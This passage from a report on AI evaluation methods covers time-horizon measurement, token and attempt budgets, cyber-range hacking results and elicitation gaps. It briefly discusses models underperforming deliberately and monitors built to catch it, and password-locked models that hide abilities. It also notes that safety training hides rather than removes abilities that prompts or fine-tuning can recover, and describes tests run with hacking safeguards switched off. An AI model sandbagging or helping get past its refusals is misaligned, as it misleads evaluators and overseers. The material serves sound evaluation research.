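The figure for private tasks leaves out the 15% or so of the suite that METR has published. Leaving out these tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Most of that drop comes from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0–50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time.

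Training on the published tasks could have produced such a pattern, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon when so few are of the relevant length.

The evidence that the shared slope is an improvement is stronger. Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each type of curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A single slope for all models gave the best predictions, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than METR's standard method on nearly all their measures.

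Errors in task length are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempt times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because these figures are noisy, many of the tasks listed as longest are probably there because their length was overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

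To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. The estimate is very uncertain, because doubling the errors sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

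Nearly all these changes shorten the 50% horizon, but counting failed human attempts would lengthen it. METR calculates task lengths only from successful attempts, yet if someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Kwa agrees that it would increase the estimated task lengths, and explains that METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. How many failures to count is therefore a matter of judgement, and it affects the horizon about as much as Barry's correction does.

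All of Barry's alternatives stay within METR's confidence interval, which is very wide for recent models. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than individual horizons, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's score. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

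### Where extra length adds no difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces. The spline could bend to fit the data, as long as difficulty never fell as tasks got longer.

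The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is, on average, not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did, on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models the two methods give almost the same curve, so a better fit doesn't solve the shortage of long tasks.

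In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its passes and failures, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on this set of tasks even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

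For tasks longer than a day, the shape of the relationship is unknown. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight. If it were flat between one day and one week, a model that could do day-long tasks would need only a small improvement to do week-long ones, and its horizon would increase sharply. If it were steep, a model could improve a great deal while its horizon hardly increased. METR's current tasks can't show which is closer to the truth, because the longest takes about 30 hours.

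### Which errors cancel out in the trend

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect individual horizons. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as typical professionals, every task length and every horizon would be double its correct value. The ratio of one model's horizon to the next would not change, so the doubling time would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the final results to check its effect. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

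An error that grows with task length affects the trend, but only slightly over the whole period. Kwa notes that the lengths of METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily until it overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, it would add only one spurious doubling over that range, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one.

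The same error matters more over a shorter period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, or 2.4 doublings. If poor estimates for long tasks had made the second figure double its true value, the rise would be only 1.4 doublings. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could be misjudging the 2025 acceleration for this reason, since people haven't been timed on most of the longer tasks.

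ErnestScribbler identifies another possible bias, which METR's public data are not enough to test. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easy tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

The doubling time also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with a human baseline, so the horizon is the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so the new horizon is the task length at which the model's falling success rate crosses the human one. When the two rates fall at similar speeds, a small improvement in the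 model moves that point a long way. The faster trend relies on human failure rates, which are questionable if people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

The evidence for rapid exponential growth up to early 2026 is strong, and errors in the human times are unlikely to overturn it. The exact rate is less certain, with the 50% horizon doubling every three to seven months depending on the period and the tasks. Future growth is even less certain. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

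## Budgets: how caps on tokens, time and attempts limit what is seen

A model's time horizon also depends on how much work it may do before the evaluator stops it. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports estimated horizons on hacking tasks under different token limits. The highest 80% time horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But another recent model's horizon also rose, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and both of those figures are well within the suite's range.

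### Where the cap comes from

Caps keep tests affordable and comparable between models. Until late 2025, they seldom made much difference to results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security-testing company Irregular, reports that older models tended to lose track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost.

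Suppose an older model solves 20 of 100 tasks within 1 million tokens and no more after that. An evaluator tries 10 million, sees no improvement, and reasonably sets the cap at 1 million. The next model solves 25 tasks within 1 million tokens and another 10 with each tenfold increase. Under the cap, it leads the older model by only 25 to 20, although it would lead by 45 to 20 at 100 million tokens.

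AISI and Irregular found a similar pattern when they ran some of their private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets (50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular). Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each further gain takes a larger increase in budget than the last, because success grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 percentage points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

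Even at the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, running a suite of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550.

AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million-token cap when it tracks progress, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the latest models also pass too many tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even under the cap, Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of the suite's longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 always passed five of them, and it always passed the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The cap therefore lowers scores enough to distinguish between models on a suite that has become too easy. This is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a low score under the cap is poor evidence for ruling out a capability.

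Calendar time before a release especially limits long runs. Evaluators can start many runs in parallel, but more computers won't shorten a run that takes a week. If it crashes on the sixth day, or the task turns out to be faulty, there may be no time for another.

### What larger budgets change

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. It tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task in ten runs. In five runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been received. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when its context window filled up, a summary replaced the earlier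 steps.

| Test | Typical published budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
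| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains in software partly reflect already generous budgets. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%, but published evaluations often allow that much already. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, and raising it more than 600-fold still did almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

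McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag hacking challenges. They counted a model as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten met that criterion at 50 million tokens, so even this large budget was too small to show how well the models could do.

A token cap affects the longest tasks most. AISI compared each task's human time with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, using its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields. Where it holds, a token cap also limits task length, and a model that could do longer tasks will run out of tokens and fail them.

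A cap can also make progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues traced the gains between generations mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Using fewer tokens per solution contributed less.

### Attacks on simulated networks

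Capture-the-flag challenges usually test one skill at a time. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to link many steps into one attack. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who capped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

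Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was still making progress at the token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a higher one. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

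McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version's average levelled off before 100 million tokens, high on the range but short of the end. The average of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but much lower. Extra tokens would probably not have helped either model much. But an evaluator who chose a cap from Sonnet 4.5's results alone would have seen no reason to pay for 100 million tokens, and would have missed most of what the next models could do.

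In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An error in the set-up had given the model a head start, and no security team defended the network.

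### Repeated attempts

Evaluators also limit how many times a model may try. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance per try, this gives 18% for 10 tries, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. An evaluator who makes 10 tries will see only failures 82% of the time and may conclude that the model can't do the task, even though an attacker who makes 200 tries will almost certainly succeed. At AISI's average of $10 a run, those 200 tries would cost $2,000, and the attacker could expect to spend about $500 per success.

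The formula exaggerates the benefit of trying again when a model keeps failing for the same reason. Suppose a model passes 2% of its runs on a suite of 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, 200 tries at each would solve about 98 of them. If it always passes two tasks and never passes the others, it would still solve only two after 200 tries at each. Real suites lie in between, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. An evaluator therefore can't tell from an average success rate what more attempts would achieve.

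Models also repeat themselves within a run. McFadyen and colleagues invited models to try a substantially different approach after each answer, and ended a run after at least three equivalent answers in a row. Even when the software told the models their answers were wrong, about 86% of unsuccessful runs on FrontierMath and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro ended this way.

Extra attempts also don't help much if nobody can recognise a success. A hacker can usually tell, because a successful attack gives them access to the target system. Someone with 200 candidate recipes for a dangerous substance might have to test each one in a laboratory. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised success by 25.2 percentage points when they got feedback on whether they were right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the lower figure is generous, because it counts a run as a success if any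 of its answers was correct, and a user who had to pick one might pick the wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most of the tests.

Failed attempts can also alert a real defender, who may notice the third attempt and block the next 197. AISI's ranges have no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

Many short attempts can't replace a long one either. If a task needs 30 million tokens, a 5-million-token run can't succeed, no matter how many times it is repeated. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, average success was 42% with the long run and 61% with the ten short runs. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with the short runs. Evaluators therefore have to report the length of each attempt as well as the total budget.

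### From eight hours to eight days

In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared people and AI agents on machine-learning research problems at several time budgets. Agents did better when time was short, but people gained more from extra hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the human experts were limited to eight hours and told to get the best score they could. They could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. At the time, evaluators had little reason to run an agent for days.

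Newer agents can keep improving for much longer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a research problem where the agent tries to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 had cut this to 3,010 steps, closing about 41% of the gap to the human record. After 8.7 days it had reached 2,726 steps, closing 82%. A 24-hour limit would have shown only about half of the progress it made by day 8.7.

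The time limit also affects rankings. After one day, Claude Sonnet 5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, at 3,120 steps to 3,180 (fewer is better). Opus 4.8 finished ahead, at 3,018 to Sonnet 5's 3,105, but it had three days and Sonnet 5 had only two. These runs don't repeat the RE-Bench comparison, because the people who set the human record didn't work to the same time limits.

### The budget behind the HAWK attack

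An ordinary test budget can fall far short of what a determined user might spend, as a result from cryptography illustrates. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. After it had survived two years of expert review, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key length. For a small version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The research took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

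That sum would pay for 10,000 of AISI's average hacking runs, or for its suite of 71 tasks about 28 times. Giving each of the suite's 355 runs the HAWK project's budget would cost $35.5 million. In a second project of similar cost, Mythos Preview wrote a billion tokens while improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. That is 20 times AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, which includes the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes.

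The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. Several copies of the model worked together and exchanged messages. One of them dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. If a test had given one copy a single short run, that run could easily have ended with the dismissal.

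The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics, so plausibly a long search mattered more than one exceptional insight. But the work on HAWK was a single project that didn't compare different budgets, so it can't show how much of the success came from the money.

### Who can afford a large budget

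Few attackers would spend $100,000 on a search that might find nothing, so a developer could reasonably argue that a capped test matches the realistic threat better than an open-ended one. If the concern is a lone amateur, a run costing $10 or $100 may be about right, but $100,000 is a small sum to a government. McFadyen and colleagues accept that low-budget results are informative about attackers with few resources, and recommend high budgets for judging what well-funded ones could do.

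The argument is weaker when the cap applies to each run, because even an amateur can pay for more than one run. It also depends on prices, and the price of a given level of hacking ability has been falling quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares expensive closed models with later ones that anyone can download. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2, an open model released less than seven months later, got as far on The Last Ones for an estimated $46.

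The price fell much more steeply on short hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about a forty-fifth of Opus 4.5's $12.50. But it did much worse on The Last Ones, so the price of carrying out a long attack hadn't fallen nearly as far. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other providers may charge more or less.

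The cost per success doesn't fall with every release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about as much per success as GPT-5.5, or slightly more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol's successor cost substantially less per successful run at the same price per token.

Part of this fall in price comes from new models, which will be tested separately. Ruling out a capability in one model depends on the price of running that model for as long as people use it. The developer of a closed model sets that price and can repeat the test before lowering it. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't withdraw it or control what they pay to run it, so a cap based on what an amateur could afford on release day may be too low a year later.

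Evaluators can report the cost of a successful attack instead of guessing an attacker's budget. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and calculating this at several caps. The cost per success is high at low caps because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the cap increases, then rises again as extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, likewise told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, that new tests should measure how much effort or money an attack requires. A developer could then compare that cost with the resources of each kind of attacker in its safety policy, and update the comparison when prices change.

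## Elicitation: how tools and prompts chosen for older models lower the score

Anthropic and METR both tested Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same subset of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in METR's, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test. The gap between testers was therefore ten times the gap between models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic elicited less of the model's capability, but other differences between the tests may have contributed.

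Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better tools, prompts or tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't.

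Training makes it harder to tell eliciting a capability from creating one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains that extra training can make a model more likely to do what it could already do, and can also add new capabilities. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability have to allow for both effects if the people who might misuse the model could afford the training.

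### How a set-up falls behind

A scaffold that suits one model may not suit the next. METR built a scaffold called Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR also uses ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Preliminary results in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing only one of these models would probably have underestimated the other.

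Tools can hold a model back in a similar way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a simple scaffold for coding tests that stops any command after 30 seconds. This limit may never affect a model that only edits files and runs short checks, but it will interrupt one that can carry out a long build or search. Having too many tools can also lower the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

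Some prompts work only on strong models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues note in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that asking a model to think step by step helped large models more than small ones. An evaluator who tried this on a small model and saw no benefit might leave it out of later tests. Prompts can also make a model perform worse. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, tells the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

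How well fine-tuning, or extra training on a particular kind of task, works depends on the quality of the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained strong models on answers from a weaker one, the strong models outperformed the weaker one but didn't reach their full ability. Examples written for older models can therefore keep newer models from performing as well as they could. Once a model is better than the available experts, nobody may be able to write good enough examples.

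Refusals lower the score too. If a model can do 60% of the tasks in a suite but refuses half of those, it scores 30%. Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and that users can recover it with cleverly worded prompts or a little fine-tuning. Evaluators therefore need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as AISI had for the two Astra models. Evaluators used to models that rarely refuse may not have arranged for one.

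Models might also underperform deliberately, and METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

### Early estimates of the gap

Davidson and colleagues measured improvements made after a model's initial training by how much more compute the developer would have needed in that training to get the same gain. In one example, a program picks the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. Training it on feedback about every step, not just the final answer, improved results by 8 percentage points. A model trained with about 200 times as much compute did 20 points better than the baseline. If performance rises with the logarithm of training compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

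Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as training with more than 5 times the compute would have, and some as much as training with more than 20 times. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the initial training. But the data came from the papers that introduced the techniques, and the researchers who developed them may have picked tests that made the gains look large. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a technique's value can change with the size of the model.

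METR (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. With the same basic scaffold, the raw version succeeded 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had a trained rating model choose among eight possible actions at each step. Success rose only to 38%, and the gain from 30% wasn't statistically significant.

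The experiment suggests that most of the gain comes from basic training in following instructions and acting as an agent, and that outsiders find it hard to add much more. METR thought its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It had included some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 agent pass at least one task in the group, which exaggerates differences between similar agents. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service.

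Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Rewarding the model's good answers, without showing it examples, also often worked. These results are encouraging for evaluators who can fine-tune, but they don't cover what a model might gain from tools, scaffolds or much longer training.

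### Recent measurements

Stein-Perlman describes a case in which Meta claimed that its hacking tests ruled out dangerous ability in one of its models. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to have dangerous hacking ability, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that. Stein-Perlman chose this and the RE-Bench case as examples of bad elicitation, so they don't show how much poor elicitation usually lowers scores.

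Elicitation also makes a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems. Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher with a scaffold from its developer, xAI, than with a public one, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. A 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

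Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison and registered the predictions in advance. Five models attempted 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant skills such as searching the web and reading files. Each model tried every question three times with each of three scaffolds: ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that made the model write a full plan before using any tools.

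| Model | Best minus worst scaffold, easier questions | Best minus worst scaffold, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

These figures leave out runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the largest gap falls from 28 points to 14. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions, but Opus, the strongest, had the largest gap on the harder ones.

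ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The planner–actor–rater and plan-first scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of structure. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 got its best score, 85%, with the plan-first scaffold, while Haiku scored only 23% with it, more than 20 points below its own best. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86% with the plan-first scaffold and 75% with the planner–actor–rater one. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing them on Haiku would have rejected one that worked well for stronger models.

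To control costs, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. A model that already plans in its reasoning may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

The effect also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a test of reproducing published research and 0.15 on a test of using websites, though the second figure could plausibly be from almost 0 to 0.58. Small studies can mislead. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 27 points, but that was only 4 tasks out of 15, and the score could vary by 2 tasks between identical runs.

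### Where the scaffold made little difference

METR found much smaller effects when it moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, which AISI developed. The move also changed the scaffolds and prompts. METR estimated the 50% time horizons of five models with both, on the same tasks:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
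| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

All these changes are small compared with the confidence intervals. If horizons double every 131 days, even the increase for Sonnet 4.5 equals about two months of progress. When METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, so those two models were probably somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the enlarged suite, however, o3's horizon was almost the same with both scaffolds, at 116 and 119 minutes.

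METR also tested commercial coding agents, because some readers suspected that its own simple scaffolds understated what models could do. It compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither commercial agent was clearly better or worse than METR's scaffold. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

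Other coding tests give similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports results for three models, each run with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. That corresponds to a typical difference of at most about 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, so the choice of scaffold could also affect its score under a tight token cap.

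*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold, 77.6% with a more elaborate one and 80.9% in Anthropic's own test.

### A small gap, or similar scaffolds?

These results are good evidence that competent scaffolds now get similar performance from the same model on software tasks, but weaker evidence that the elicitation gap is small, because the scaffolds have a lot in common. METR describes Codex as a simple loop like ReAct, with a better file-editing tool and more elaborate prompts. Claude Code's main agent is also a loop, although it can start other agents to help. If all the scaffolds lack something that a model could use, their scores will be similar but too low.

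But Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised their agents for their own models, while METR hadn't optimised its scaffolds for any one company's models. If large gains were easy to find, companies that sell coding agents would probably have found them. One reason to doubt this is that they built these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 often finished a run in Codex by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR's researcher thinks small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could moderately improve results.

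The comparison is also too imprecise to rule out a gap that matters. METR's researcher doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit Codex better, would more than double the horizon. But even one doubling equals more than four months of progress at the recent rate and could take a model past a capability threshold.

METR picks a scaffold for each new model and does more elicitation than evaluators who reuse last year's set-up. But Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others.

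The results for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that weak elicitation can still lower a model's score by 15 to 30 points, even in coding. Outside software, there is less evidence that different scaffolds produce similar scores, and the results on GAIA and the website test suggest that they often don't. METR found little difference between scaffolds on its own tasks, but it would be risky to assume that the gap is also small in hacking or biology.

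### Allowing for later improvement

Developers can make up for imperfect elicitation with a safety margin, an allowance for improvements after the test. According to METR's 2024 study, these improvements could come from the developer, who may keep working on the model before the next round of tests, or from outsiders, especially if they steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

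One way to add a margin is to lower the pass mark. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. It reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate can probably be made much more reliable without great effort. By 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic was giving models only one attempt at its AI research tasks.

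Another way is to estimate the later improvement and add it to the score. Suppose a model scores 30% and the developer needs to show that its true score is below 50%. METR's work on tools and prompts in 2024 added 8 points. Adding that margin brings the model to 38%, so the developer can still make the claim. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had added 25 points, which would bring the model to 55%.

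The larger margin may still be justified for a model that has already had such training. About six months after METR published its study, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. Evaluators who based their margin on better tools and prompts could not have anticipated how much models would gain from a new kind of training.

Even for familiar techniques, the gain depends on the model and the tasks. In Starace's study, the choice of scaffold changed Opus 4.7's score by 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones, so a margin based on the easier questions would have been far too small for the harder ones. Margins in percentage points also don't carry over between suites. Under the item-response formula, an improvement that raises a model's score from 30% to 38% on one suite would raise it from 5% to only 7% on a harder one.

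METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating outside human control. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR considered it a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because it saw no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, training incentives or access. A risk-critical change in any of these would have given METR less reason to rely on its earlier conclusion.

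Developers' own policies can be vague about how they take later improvements into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 25% on this point. The framework refers to a "safety buffer", but the reviewers wanted to know which improvements the buffer covers and how the company forecast them.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use smaller margins if they monitored how customers use a model and blocked risky enhancements. That can work while the developer controls access. If the model's weights are public or have been stolen, the margin has to cover any enhancements people may later add.

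## Behaviour that the score has no way to record

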